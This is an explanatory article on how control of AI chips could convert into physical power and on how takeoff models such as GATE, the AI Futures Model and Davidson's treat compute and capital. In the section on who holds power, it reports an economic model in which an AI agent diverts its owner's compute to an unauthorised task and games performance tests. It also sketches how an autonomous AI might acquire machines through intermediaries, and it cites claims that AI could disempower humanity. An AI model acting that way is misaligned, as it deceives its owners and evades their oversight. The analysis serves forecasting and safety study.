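# How computing resources turn into physical power, and why AI takeoff models disagree about the rate

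## What it means to convert compute into physical power

Converting compute into physical power means using control of AI chips to gain control of material things, such as buildings, machines and weapons, and through them power over other people. Compute here means the chips that train and run AI systems, or the calculations those chips perform. The conversion happens in stages. The calculations produce useful cognitive work, the work earns money, and the money pays for labour and machines. Economists, AI forecasters and hardware analysts have each studied some of these stages, but their estimates of the overall rate differ by orders of magnitude. The rate matters because it would affect how fast advanced AI could change the world and who would hold power during that change.

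An actor could control a million AI chips and own no factories. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the AI hardware research group Epoch AI, puts the AI company Anthropic at the equivalent of about 1.19 million Nvidia H100 chips in December 2025. Its estimate for Meta's frontier lab is 996,000, with a 90% interval from 606,000 to 1.6 million. A million was then about a sixteenth of the world's working stock, according to the best guess in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. An actor with that many chips would already depend on the physical world for electricity. OpenAI reported 1.9 gigawatts for a fleet that Epoch AI puts at 1.7 million H100-equivalents, so a million would need a little over one gigawatt.

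This month, the actor can run AI models and sell their work, or rent out the chips. With a million chips, it could also carry out dozens of training runs at once, each on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. It has to rely on people and firms that already own tools and trucks for anything it wants done in the physical world. It can hire contractors, buy goods already in stock, and have AI systems instruct the workers.

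Within a year it can lease factory space, buy machines already in production and start to build. It will probably not finish much, because a new factory takes one to two years today, according to *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note from Forethought on how AI could speed up physical production. Within five years it could own several factories, and if robots can make more robots by then, their output could compound. The original chips may be worth little by that time. *Compute As Money* (2025), an essay on whether compute could take over the role of money, notes that hardware has historically lost value through wear and obsolescence, though it could gain value if demand outran supply.

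### Compute, takeoff and physical power

AI chips differ widely in speed, so analysts express a mixed stock as a number of H100s, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists the H100's peak rate as 1,979 trillion operations per second, so a million H100s have a peak of about 2 × 10²¹ operations per second.

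Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calls the unit an imperfect proxy because it is based on a chip's specification, and actual performance can differ from that. Forecasters still use it. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a widely read AI scenario, adopts a similar unit because processing performance is directly relevant to training and is a strong proxy for inference, the running of a trained model.

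Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it, so it includes the software quality that a count of chips leaves out. In Davidson's (2023) *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, one operation with 2025 software might be worth ten with 2020 software. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains where such a multiplier comes from. If a new training method reaches the same capability with a tenth of the compute, the same chips can do what previously took ten times as many.

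*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that many of the gains behind the multiplier depend on scale. Developers who train at the compute frontier see efficiency improve by a factor of tens of thousands, while smaller developers' gains are much closer to the pace of hardware progress. Two actors with different numbers of chips can therefore differ more in effective compute than in hardware. The size of the measured gain also depends on which older algorithm is the baseline. A tenfold gain in training does not necessarily mean ten times as many AI workers, because the number of copies an actor can run depends on how much compute inference takes.

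Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and each model sets its own start and end points. Davidson measures from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily automate 100%. The median across the simulations is about three years. AI could meet this definition without any new factories being built. The longer *Takeoff speeds report* that accompanies the summary therefore separates the takeoff of capabilities from the takeoff of impacts, and warns that either could be faster than the other. Regulation could keep capable systems out of the economy for decades, or AI could have almost no economic effect until it forcibly disempowers humanity.

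Physical capacity is the ability to make, move, repair or destroy material things, through people, robots or other machines. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, use "effector" for the part that does the moving, such as an arm or an excavator's shovel. Having more effectors changes the world faster, and intelligence reduces waste in making those changes.

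Physical power is the part of physical capacity that its holder controls and can use to affect others. A city's plumbers together have a lot of physical capacity, but a customer who pays one of them for an hour gains little control over it, because the plumber will do only plumbing, for only that hour, and can leave before it ends.

### The conversion chain

The stages fit into one line of arithmetic:

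**physical capacity = chips × human-equivalent work per chip × money earned per unit of work × physical work bought per dollar**

Human-equivalent work is cognitive work measured by the time a competent person would need to do it. If the second term is in hours per chip per month, the third in dollars per hour and the fourth in hours of physical labour per dollar, multiplying the terms gives hours of physical labour per month. A last step, from physical capacity to power over others, has no agreed unit. That power depends on what other people own and can defend, and on whether they comply.

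The equation is true by definition, just as a shop's revenue equals its number of customers times their average spending. It does not imply that twice the chips will yield twice the physical work, because the terms affect one another. For example, an actor that floods the market with cognitive work lowers the price of that work, so a larger second term brings a smaller third.

Some routes also skip a link. SpaceX rents part of its computing capacity to customers that include Anthropic and Google, which turns chips into money without selling any AI work. An AI system that persuades people to do something gets physical work without paying for it. *Compute As Money* lists this kind of direct influence among the things compute can obtain. It also says that money converts into other things because people accept it, whereas compute converts because AI does the work. An actor that nobody will trade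 with therefore keeps its cognitive work but loses the two links that run through a market, along with most of the workers it could have hired.

### Why a ratio needs a unit, a time span and a scale

The conversion ratio is the physical capacity gained within a stated time per unit of compute or money spent. "Ten robots per million dollars" is incomplete because it omits how soon the robots arrive and how many the buyer wants.

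Suppose a buyer can get 1,000 robots this year at $100,000 each, or ten robots per million dollars. If it wants 2,000 instead, it has to outbid other customers and pay for overtime, which raises the price of every robot to $150,000 and the total bill from $100 million to $300 million. The average ratio, total robots divided by total spending, falls to 6.7 robots per million dollars. The marginal ratio, the return on the additional money, is only five per million, because the second thousand robots added $200 million to the bill. Extrapolating from the smaller order would have predicted 3,000 robots for $300 million.

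Over several years, the marginal ratio may recover or even rise above the average, because high prices give manufacturers a reason to build plants, and they usually learn to make each unit more cheaply as production grows. Rushing the expansion lowers the ratio. Forethought estimates that doubling the robot population in five months would require building factories in weeks, about fifty times faster than now, at very large extra cost if it is possible at all. It expects only a small penalty for a doubling in two years.

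The same effect can appear at the other end of the chain. The *Takeoff speeds report* assumes that AI will do a task more cheaply than a person soon after it becomes able to do that task, but adds in a footnote that demand for chips could push prices back up once AI contributes trillions of dollars to the economy. How far prices rise depends on how quickly chip production can grow. A ratio measured on one company's purchases this year may therefore be correct for those purchases but a poor estimate of what a whole industry could buy, or what the same company could buy with a hundred times the money.

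### Substitutes and complements

Rising prices are one reason why more compute may bring a less than proportional increase in physical capacity. Another is that production also needs physical equipment, which better planning can't fully replace. For example, a building site with one crane is limited by how much that crane can lift, however good the plans are. This limit would remain even if every price stayed fixed.

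Economists express this with elasticities. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines an elasticity as the percentage change in an output that follows from a one per cent change in one input, with the other inputs held fixed. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which producers shift the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one per cent. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits output.

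The usual formula is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution function, or CES. In Kording and Marinescu's version, output Y comes from a physical input P and an intelligence input I:

**Y = [τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ)**

The weight τ, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of the physical input. The exponent ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. It is negative when the inputs are complements and between 0 and 1 when they are substitutes. One way to see the effect of ρ is to give the two inputs equal weight, start both at 1 so that output is also 1, and let only intelligence grow.

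| Intelligence input | Output, σ = 0.5 | Output, σ = 1 | Output, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| without limit | 2 | no ceiling | no ceiling |

With σ at 0.5, a hundredfold increase in intelligence almost doubles output, and no further increase can fully double it. With σ at 2, the same increase multiplies output by thirty. (At σ = 1 the formula above is undefined, so the column uses the simpler function that the formula approaches.) People who agree about the world's supply of chips can therefore disagree about its economic effect by an order of magnitude because they assume different values of σ. The growth model in the *Takeoff speeds report* has a similar ceiling, with unlimited cognitive labour raising GDP only about fourfold if physical capital and technology are held fixed.

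Most economists who write on the question treat intelligence and physical inputs as complements. "We kind of need actual stuff," Kording told Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news service. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) makes a similar point about "weak links", noting that computers invert matrices extremely fast but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

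The direction seems right for the short run, but the number is much less certain. Kording and Marinescu borrowed their elasticity between intelligence and physical work from an estimate for capital and labour in manufacturing, rather than measuring it. Their evidence that extra intelligence already brings diminishing returns comes from human IQ, scientific research, earlier information technology and early studies of chatbots. It may not apply well to far more capable AI.

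The ceiling also assumes that the physical input is fixed. Over a longer period, intelligence can help increase that input by designing better machines or directing the construction of more of them. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) also treat physical capital and cognitive input as complements, but they expect owners to keep accumulating capital, so that in the long run it grows at the same rate as cognitive input and output. In their account, physical capital is the bottleneck, and its owners receive a rising share of income.

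Papers differ on what that bottleneck includes. Growiec and colleagues count computing hardware as physical capital, together with robots, while Kording and Marinescu count AI chips as part of intelligence. The actor with a million chips and no factories therefore has a lot of the scarce input under one definition and little under the other.

### An AI, a company and a state

Who holds physical power matters a great deal, because different people can cut the chain from compute to power at different places. The holder's identity matters less for some other questions, such as inequality among a country's households. Growiec and colleagues point out that income captured by an autonomous AI has the same effect on that inequality as income captured by foreign owners.

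An AI that acts on its own does not own the chips it runs on, but it may in practice be able to decide how some of them are used. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), an economic model from the Bank for International Settlements, divides a firm's computing capacity between useful services and an unauthorised task. The owner keeps formal authority but cannot reverse an allocation that the AI agent has already carried out. For such an agent, the conversion of compute into physical power starts with the diverted capacity, not the whole fleet. In Pinter's main example, the agent uses this capacity to pass performance tests without delivering the software its owner wanted, which falls far short of acquiring machines. To acquire them, an AI would need people or firms to hold its money and sign its contracts, knowingly or not, and each of them might notice and stop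 helping.

A company can do all of this openly because it has legal title, bank accounts and staff, and can lease a factory. But its hold on its compute may be weak. Cloud providers own virtually all the capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's documentation. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world total at the end of 2025. A laboratory that rents a million chips depends on the chips' owners as well as on courts and regulators.

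States already have armies, police forces and public works, so they need compute more to direct the people they command than to acquire labour, and they can tax or requisition what they lack. They can also deny compute to others. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that this is practical because AI chips are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain. Governments already finance chip production, restrict exports to competitors and subsidise access for favoured users. Where a state blocks access, money no longer buys compute at any price. Forethought adds that if robots and factories could quickly build more of themselves, a nation that led in both AI and robotics could gain a decisive economic and military advantage over the rest of the world.

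## How takeoff models represent compute and physical capital

Forecasts of how soon AI could shift the balance of power between companies or states often rest on takeoff models, sets of equations that project AI progress from assumptions about chips, software and research. These models differ in how much of the physical world they represent. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, from 2023, includes a stock of physical capital, meaning buildings, machines and other equipment. The AI Futures Model, first released in December 2025, has no physical capital apart from chips. Epoch AI's GATE, from 2025, includes physical capital and makes rapid expansion of it costly. None of the three has a separate quantity for robots or armed force.

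### The Full Takeoff Model

Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, treats takeoff as a journey with a distance and a speed. The distance is the extra effective compute that developers need to get from an AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to one that can do them all. Davidson's best guess is 10,000 times as much, or four orders of magnitude, though anything from one to eight seems plausible to him. The speed is the growth of effective compute in the largest training run, which depends on three quantities:

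**effective compute = software × operations per dollar × dollars spent**

Because the quantities multiply, their growth rates add. Effective compute would grow ninefold in a year, a little less than one order of magnitude, if software efficiency doubled, the number of operations per dollar rose by 50%, and developers tripled their spending.

Davidson first estimated takeoff speed from human investment alone, assuming nobody put the AI systems to work. Under that assumption, effective compute initially grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. The rate falls to 0.4 once the largest training run can no longer take a growing fraction of the world's AI chips. It averages about 0.5, so crossing four orders of magnitude takes eight years.

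The full simulation adds an economy. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a short mathematical summary, its core is three CES production functions: one for goods and services, one for hardware research and one for software research. In outline, each has the same inputs:

**output = F(K, L, C, A, TFP)**

K is capital, L is human labour, C is effective compute and A is the level of automation. Total factor productivity (TFP) covers whatever else makes the inputs more productive.

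At each step, the simulation puts part of its output back into capital, chips and research. The research makes chips cheaper and algorithms better, so the next large training run uses more effective compute. AI then automates more tasks, which raises output and research in the following step. Diminishing returns to research weaken this loop, as do tasks that AI can't yet do, which hold back the rest. The modeller sets the paths of labour and TFP in advance.

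A more careful treatment of investment and bottlenecks lengthens Davidson's best-guess takeoff from eight years to about twelve, and letting AI speed up research and the economy cuts it to about five. Davidson then ran the model on many combinations of assumptions and got a median of about three years. Some combinations make AI research easier to automate than the rest of the economy, and others make human-level AI easy to train, which rules out a long distance. Takeoff takes less than 0.8 years in a tenth of the runs and more than 12.5 years in another tenth. The mathematical summary gives a slightly longer median of 3.6 years.

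Davidson's personal range for the same two percentiles is wider than the model's, at 0.3 to 20 years. He adjusted the model's results by eye for sudden jumps in capability, which would shorten takeoff, and for delays in training and deploying AI, which would lengthen it.

Physical capital affects the result in Davidson's model, but only as a single stock, so a million dollars' worth of warehouses counts the same as a million dollars' worth of machine tools. Davidson lists among the model's limitations that it ignores delays, which can be long for factories.

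The milestones leave out physical work too. A task counts as cognitive if a person could do it remotely or does it with the brain. For a plumber, that includes looking at the leak and deciding how to fix it. At the 100% milestone, AI can do all of the plumber's thinking, but a person or machine still has to do the repair. Davidson values the 20% milestone at about $10 trillion a year, which is a fifth of the half of world GDP (about $100 trillion) that goes to labour. He notes that this is a little high because many tasks are partly physical.

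In an online discussion of the report, Davidson described how human-level AI might close the gap, using vaccine production as the example. The AI could plan how to use all American factories and transport, instruct the workers in real time and train new ones. More speculatively, it might soon design robots to do the work. This is a reasonable account of how cognitive work could become physical work, but the model has no equation for any of these steps.

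The model can forecast when GDP will grow by 30% a year, or when AI's cognitive output will exceed that of ten billion people. Davidson says it can't forecast events such as superhuman persuasion or unaligned AI killing everyone.

The model's median forecast for human-level AI, 2043, now looks too late. Compute and algorithms have since improved faster than Davidson assumed, and newer data move the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

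### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model, built by the AI Futures Project (the group behind AI 2027), omits most of the economy in Davidson's model and represents research inside a leading AI company in more detail. Its main output is a projection of how well AI can automate and speed up AI software research over time.

The model has two milestones on the way to full automation of that research. The first is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The second is the Superhuman AI Researcher, which is reached when the company would do better with automated researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. Reaching the second milestone requires research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. The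 model also covers later AI progress, past the top human experts and towards superintelligence.

Two equations carry most of the argument:

**research effort = research taste × experiment throughput**

**dS/dt = S^(1−β) × research effort**

S is the efficiency of AI software, and β measures how much harder further progress becomes as software improves. Dividing the second equation by S shows that S grows at a rate equal to research effort divided by S^β. Suppose a company's software becomes ten times as efficient. To keep improving it at the same percentage rate, the company needs ten times the research effort if β is 1, and about three times if β is 0.5.

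AI can supply that extra effort, because its research taste improves with effective compute, and better software raises effective compute. If taste improves faster than the research gets harder, each doubling of capability takes less time than the one before. Otherwise progress slows until the company gets more chips. Better coding helps less and less over time, because even programmers who work instantly have to wait for chips to run their experiments. The simulations range from a takeoff of a few months to one that fizzles out.

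Factories and electricity appear in this model only through the supply of chips. Growth in compute can slow if chip production, investment or energy runs short. The model leaves out the automation of hardware research, chip manufacturing and the wider economy.

Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, used his judgement to correct for some of this. With his settings, the model gives a 43% chance that AI will go from Automated Coder to superintelligence in under three years. He raised that to 60%, largely because automated hardware production and a more automated economy could add compute even if software progress alone stalled. He therefore accounted for the physical economy's effect on the speed of AI progress, but did not estimate how much AI could build or move.

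The project has revised the model several times in 2026. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Coding had progressed faster than they expected. Their main evidence was the time horizon, a measure from the AI testing organisation METR of the length of tasks AI can complete, based on how long a person would need to do them.

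By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they assume that the part of that factor above 1 keeps doubling. Engineers who work 1.5 times as fast today would work twice as fast after one doubling and three times as fast after two.

In November, the model's forecasts turned out to be too slow. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that most of the acceleration came from AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpreted this as AI speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even their most aggressive forecast from August had given less than a 4% chance of such a speedup by November. When they kept only the simulated runs that matched the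 1.7 figure, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher became February 2027. Adding an estimate of 1.2 for May made the forecast somewhat later.

All the forecasters now expect that milestone in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They have possible explanations for the model's error but no firm conclusion. The model was designed to project research speed, so its error is a reason to be careful with conclusions about anything beyond that. White-collar automation, as the forecasters define it, could arrive before anyone builds another factory or robot.

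### The modelling in *AI 2040*

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* deals more with the physical economy. The scenario, published in July 2026, describes a policy called Plan A, under which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence and then delay it until 2040. *AI 2040* recommends the policy but presents its effects as predictions. The AI Futures Project explained at the launch that superintelligence would arrive in the scenario's world in 2030 if the two governments did not intervene.

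The project split its analysis into supplements, including a takeoff forecast, a paper on economics, another on compute and an interactive tool for exploring economic growth. In the story, the United States has explosive growth, citizens receive a dividend, and the two countries' shares of the world's robots are adjusted. The AI Futures Model is much narrower in scope and does not model any economy outside the AI company.

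The scenario also includes the use of force against chips. The two sides deliberately enter "mutually assured compute destruction", a term that echoes nuclear deterrence. A country can lose its compute because its rival has the physical power to destroy the chips. Models that treat chip supply as a smooth curve cannot represent such an event.

Compute is the main limit on a secret project that breaks the agreement. In the scenario's modelling, such a project has about a thirtieth of the compute that leading laboratories had before the deal, even if the cheaters prepare well. Its estimated chance of secretly developing AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2040 is around 10%. A central assumption is that radically better designs, which need far less compute than the frontier uses, are rare. If the cheaters succeeded, what they could do with the AI would also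 depend on their factories, workers and weapons.

### GATE

Epoch AI built *GATE* (2025), the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, to combine AI forecasting with standard growth economics. It has three linked parts: the first turns investment into effective compute, the second turns effective compute into automated tasks, and the third turns automation into economic output, some of which is reinvested in AI.

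In the automation part, compute does two jobs. More compute for training and running AI widens the range of tasks that AI can do, and more of it also increases the number of "digital workers" on each task. The economic part then combines human and AI labour with two other inputs:

**output = F(labour, K, fixed factor)**

K is capital other than compute, such as machines and buildings. The fixed factor represents things that investment can't increase, such as land or natural resources. The function has constant returns to scale, so doubling all three inputs doubles output. If the fixed factor stays constant, doubling the other two less than doubles output. Users can adjust the fixed factor's weight to set how much physical limits constrain a fully automated economy.

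GATE also imposes adjustment costs on both compute and other capital, so expanding either quickly costs extra. This applies the robot buyer's falling marginal ratio to a whole economy. GATE is more realistic on this point than a model that converts money into equipment at a constant rate, but its result depends on the adjustment cost the user enters.

GATE treats labour less realistically. As its modellers acknowledge, it doesn't distinguish manual from cognitive tasks, and it automates all of them through effective compute. It can therefore automate a bricklayer's job without requiring anyone to build a robot that lays bricks. The model may have plenty of capital by then, but it leaves out the step from thinking to moving things, which matters most for physical capacity. With its median settings, GATE reaches full automation in 2034. That date is probably too early for manual work if robots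 lag behind software, and GATE can't show by how much.

GATE also has no rival owners. A single benevolent planner chooses all saving and investment to maximise the consumption of a representative household. GATE uses this planner to avoid arbitrary assumptions about how AI markets will work. Users can therefore study how much the world would produce, but not which company or state would control the machines.

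### Why modellers count in compute

One reason to put compute at the centre of a takeoff model is that people can measure it. Analysts can count chips and estimate how many operations a training run used, but they have no comparable unit for the quality of a research idea. Davidson's opening question, how much harder full automation is than partial automation, also has no obvious unit until it is restated in terms of effective compute.

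Compute is also scarce, so its uses compete. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) divides a laboratory's chips among serving customers, improving AI and making it safer, with the three fractions adding up to 1. A chip that is answering customers' questions can't train a new model at the same time, so a modeller who knows how a laboratory allocates its chips knows a lot about what it is giving up.

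The most useful property of compute may be that other inputs can be measured in terms of it. Effective compute, for example, counts better algorithms as additional compute. The AI Futures Model does something similar with evidence about coding. Its modellers can use any of time horizons, coding uplift or company revenue to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would require.

AI labour can also be valued in compute. Suppose a company has 1,000 chips running coding agents and 1,000 running experiments. If moving one chip from the agents to the experiments would speed up research, the company should move it, and continue until another move brings no gain. At that point, one more chip would speed up research equally in either use, so the modeller can compare labour and experiments in units of compute, as an economist compares apples and steel in dollars.

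*GATE* acknowledges that effective compute, though convenient, reduces algorithmic progress to a single dimension, and that its model leaves out the availability and quality of data. Davidson's model also leaves out data. These omissions are limited to AI research, where they could matter a great deal.

Physical capital raises a different difficulty. One can calculate how many H100-equivalents cost as much as a crane, but equal prices don't mean that the chips could lift a beam, or that their owner could find a thousand cranes for sale at the same price. Converting better algorithms into compute works for a training run because both do the same job and one can replace the other. Whether a share of compute can also stand for a share of power is a separate question.

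### Models of research speed as forecasts of power

A model can reasonably leave out factories when including them wouldn't improve its analysis. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* looks only at software, and compares the feedback from AI that does AI research with the diminishing returns to that research. It finds that software has been improving faster than the number of researchers has grown, which makes an accelerating loop more likely.

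METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) treats research taste and software engineering as one skill. Its model is therefore meant to forecast when AI research becomes automated, not the takeoff that follows. If superhuman taste made research far more efficient, takeoff could be faster than the model predicts.

Ho (2026) argues in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* that people often go straight from automated research to vast physical projects, such as a Dyson sphere (a hypothetical structure around a star that would capture its energy), without considering what it would take to build them. Some researchers do study physical production. Binder (2026), for instance, estimates in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. Such estimates have to come from models of industry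 rather than models of AI research.

Forecasters still draw conclusions about power from research models. Davidson wrote that by the time AI can replace all human cognitive work, it could very likely disempower humanity permanently if it wanted to. *AI 2040* warns that a few people, or even one, could be "effectively in control of the world's only army of superintelligences" for some months. Both claims may be correct. An AI that surpassed every expert might need very few machines of its own if people followed its instructions. But the claims rest on arguments about what such an AI could do in the world, and a date from a takeoff model doesn't strengthen those arguments.

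Gan's paper shows what happens when someone builds that step into the mathematics. Gan, an economist, asks how long the United States and China could keep an agreement to pause AI development. The AI part of the model is:

**dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε**

F is capability, from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 for AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. K is installed compute here, though it stands for capital in the other models, and x is the fraction of that compute used for capability research. The function φ makes research ten times as fast at the end of takeoff as at the beginning for the same compute. With ε at 0.5, quadrupling the research compute doubles the pace. Gan takes an 18-month takeoff from the AI Futures Project's figures and assumes that compute doubles every six months. Progress reaches the halfway mark after about 15 months and covers the other half in the last three.

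Gan then adds a second country that starts six months behind. If the leader pauses, the follower needs 12 months to catch up. Compute keeps growing during a pause, so after two years of mutual restraint a cheating follower would need only 5.74 months. As the pause continues, each side has less time to respond to cheating, and deterring it takes more monitoring. In the main example, the countries can sustain voluntary cooperation only until month 18.9.

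Gan's equations don't include factories, robots or weapons. To get from capability to strategic advantage, Gan assumes how much warning each country needs and how much it values each outcome. In one version, a leader that breaks the agreement gains a decisive advantage after 12 months of full-speed progress. If the leader then needed three years to turn better AI into better weapons, its rival would have much longer to respond. Twelve months might be too long, however, if the leader could do serious damage through software alone. Gan describes the numbers as an illustrative scenario, and they are best read that way because the least certain step, from capability to strategic advantage, is an assumption.

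Changing the physical world while leaving AI research alone is a simple test of what these models can show about power. Halving the number of soldiers or car factories changes nothing in the AI Futures Model, but halving the capital stock in the Full Takeoff Model or *GATE* slows automation because it reduces output and therefore the money available for AI. Neither of those two models would show whether one country could defeat another.

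The table sets out what each model contains.

| Model | What it tracks over time | What drives the change | Factories and machines | Robots | Armed force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model | Effective compute, automation, capital, GDP | Reinvestment and AI's help with hardware and software research | One undivided stock | No separate quantity | None |
| AI Futures Model | Software efficiency, coding automation, research taste | Research effort and the supply of chips | Only as limits on chip supply | None | None |
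| *AI 2040* | AI capability, compute and economic growth | An international agreement that slows AI development | Part of the scenario's economy | Shares held by the US and China | Threats to destroy chips |
| *GATE* | Effective compute, automation, capital, output, consumption | Investment by a single planner | A stock that is costly to expand quickly | No separate quantity | None |
| Forethought's software model | AI software progress and research effort | Feedback from AI research against diminishing returns | None | None | None |
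| Gan's model | Installed compute, AI capability, safety knowledge | Compute growth, AI's help with research, diffusion between countries | None | None | None; strategic advantage is assumed |

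## How much work and money a unit of compute yields

The first step in turning compute into physical power is using chips to do cognitive work, and the second is earning money from that work. In 2025, each chip that OpenAI used to run its models did the work of perhaps 15 people, counting only tasks the models could do, though the true figure could plausibly be below one or in the hundreds. The evidence for the second step is firmer because companies publish accounts. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned revenue at a yearly rate of about $20 million per megawatt of computing capacity and spent more than half of it on compute.

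### The world's stock of AI chips

Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Some were still in transit or waiting for installation. About 16 million were running if chips take one quarter to go into service, or about 12 million if they take two.

The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for the five leading developers at the end of 2025. The last column divides each by 16 million.

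| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Part of the world's working stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million | 4% |

Together they used a little under 40% of the working stock. Google and Meta own far more chips than their laboratories use, but both also need chips for advertising and recommendation systems, and Google rents many to cloud customers. Neither company says exactly how it divides its chips, so the figures for their laboratories involve a lot of guesswork.

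OpenAI and Anthropic hold a growing share of the world's computing power. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's total tripled. Epoch AI calculates that if the two companies together started with 20% of the total and their share grew by a third each year, they would have about 80% within five years. After that, their computing power could grow only as fast as chip production.

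Dylan Patel, who founded the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, expects this sooner. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (2026), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he forecasts that the two companies will take 40–50% of the compute added in 2027. They earn more from each chip than anyone else, so they can outbid other buyers. But he thinks regulation, or owners who would rather keep their chips, could prevent it.

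### From chips to digital workers

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 how many "digital workers" OpenAI could deploy. One digital worker is the amount of AI output that matches a person's eight-hour day. The calculation uses tokens, the word fragments in which language models read and write:

**digital workers = tokens produced per day ÷ tokens per human working day**

Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's daily token output in two ways, the first of which started from hardware. OpenAI then had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and used about 44% of them, or 480,000, for inference. Chips in service run well below their peak rate, and Epoch AI assumed 5–30% of it, which comes to about 10²⁵ operations a day. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, probably needed 100 billion to 600 billion operations per token, so the chips could produce very roughly 10 trillion to 100 trillion tokens a day.

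The second estimate started from usage. ChatGPT was sending about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, that makes 16 trillion tokens a day. Developers who connect directly to OpenAI's models might add another quarter, for a total of 20 trillion. Epoch AI combined the two estimates into a median of 19 trillion.

It is much harder to estimate how many tokens match a day of human work. People think at about 380 words a minute, which is around 240,000 tokens in eight hours. But a token from GPT-5 may accomplish less than a token of human thought. On software tasks from a METR study that compared AI with people, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for each hour a person would need. That is 800,000 to 8 million tokens for an eight-hour day, so the lowest and highest estimates differ by a factor of more than 30.

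| Basis of comparison | Tokens per human working day | Digital workers from 19 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of human thought | 240,000 | 80 million |
| Software tasks, fewest tokens | 800,000 | 24 million |
| Software tasks, most tokens | 8 million | 2.4 million |

Epoch AI combined both kinds of comparison and got a median estimate of 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The median is 15 workers per inference chip, or about five hours of human-equivalent work for every hour a chip runs.

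Some earlier estimates divided an actor's computing power by that of a human brain. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, OpenAI's 10²⁵ operations a day would match only about 100,000 brains working around the clock, or 350,000 people working eight hours a day. The brain's computing power is very uncertain. The method also assumes that AI needs as many operations as a brain to do the same work, which the evidence from tasks doesn't support.

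### An estimate from prices

*Compute as People*, by the blogger caseymilkweed, started from prices instead. In METR's study, AI work that cost about $80 at the developers' list prices replaced about 13 hours of human labour, or about $6 an hour. That was about half of what Amazon charged for an hour on an H100. Half an hour on an H100 therefore did an hour of expert work, on tasks that the models could already complete.

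By this estimate, a chip does two hours of human work per hour, compared with five in Epoch AI's estimate. The two are close for such rough calculations, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both rely on METR's software tasks and the estimate from prices depends heavily on what a chip costs to rent. Amazon's price implies about $12 an hour, but Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic paid about $1.95 in 2024. At that rate, $6 would buy three hours on a chip, so a chip would do only a third of an hour of human work per hour. However, the list price of AI work includes the developer's profit, so the computing may have cost less than $6, which would raise the estimate.

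caseymilkweed then applied the ratio to the world's chips. At the end of 2024, about 4 million H100-equivalents could have supplied 8 million hours of work every hour if they had done nothing but run models. The world has about a billion knowledge workers. Even an AI able to do every office job would have added only about 1% to that workforce, or a little over 2% if one allows for people working eight hours a day while chips run for 24.

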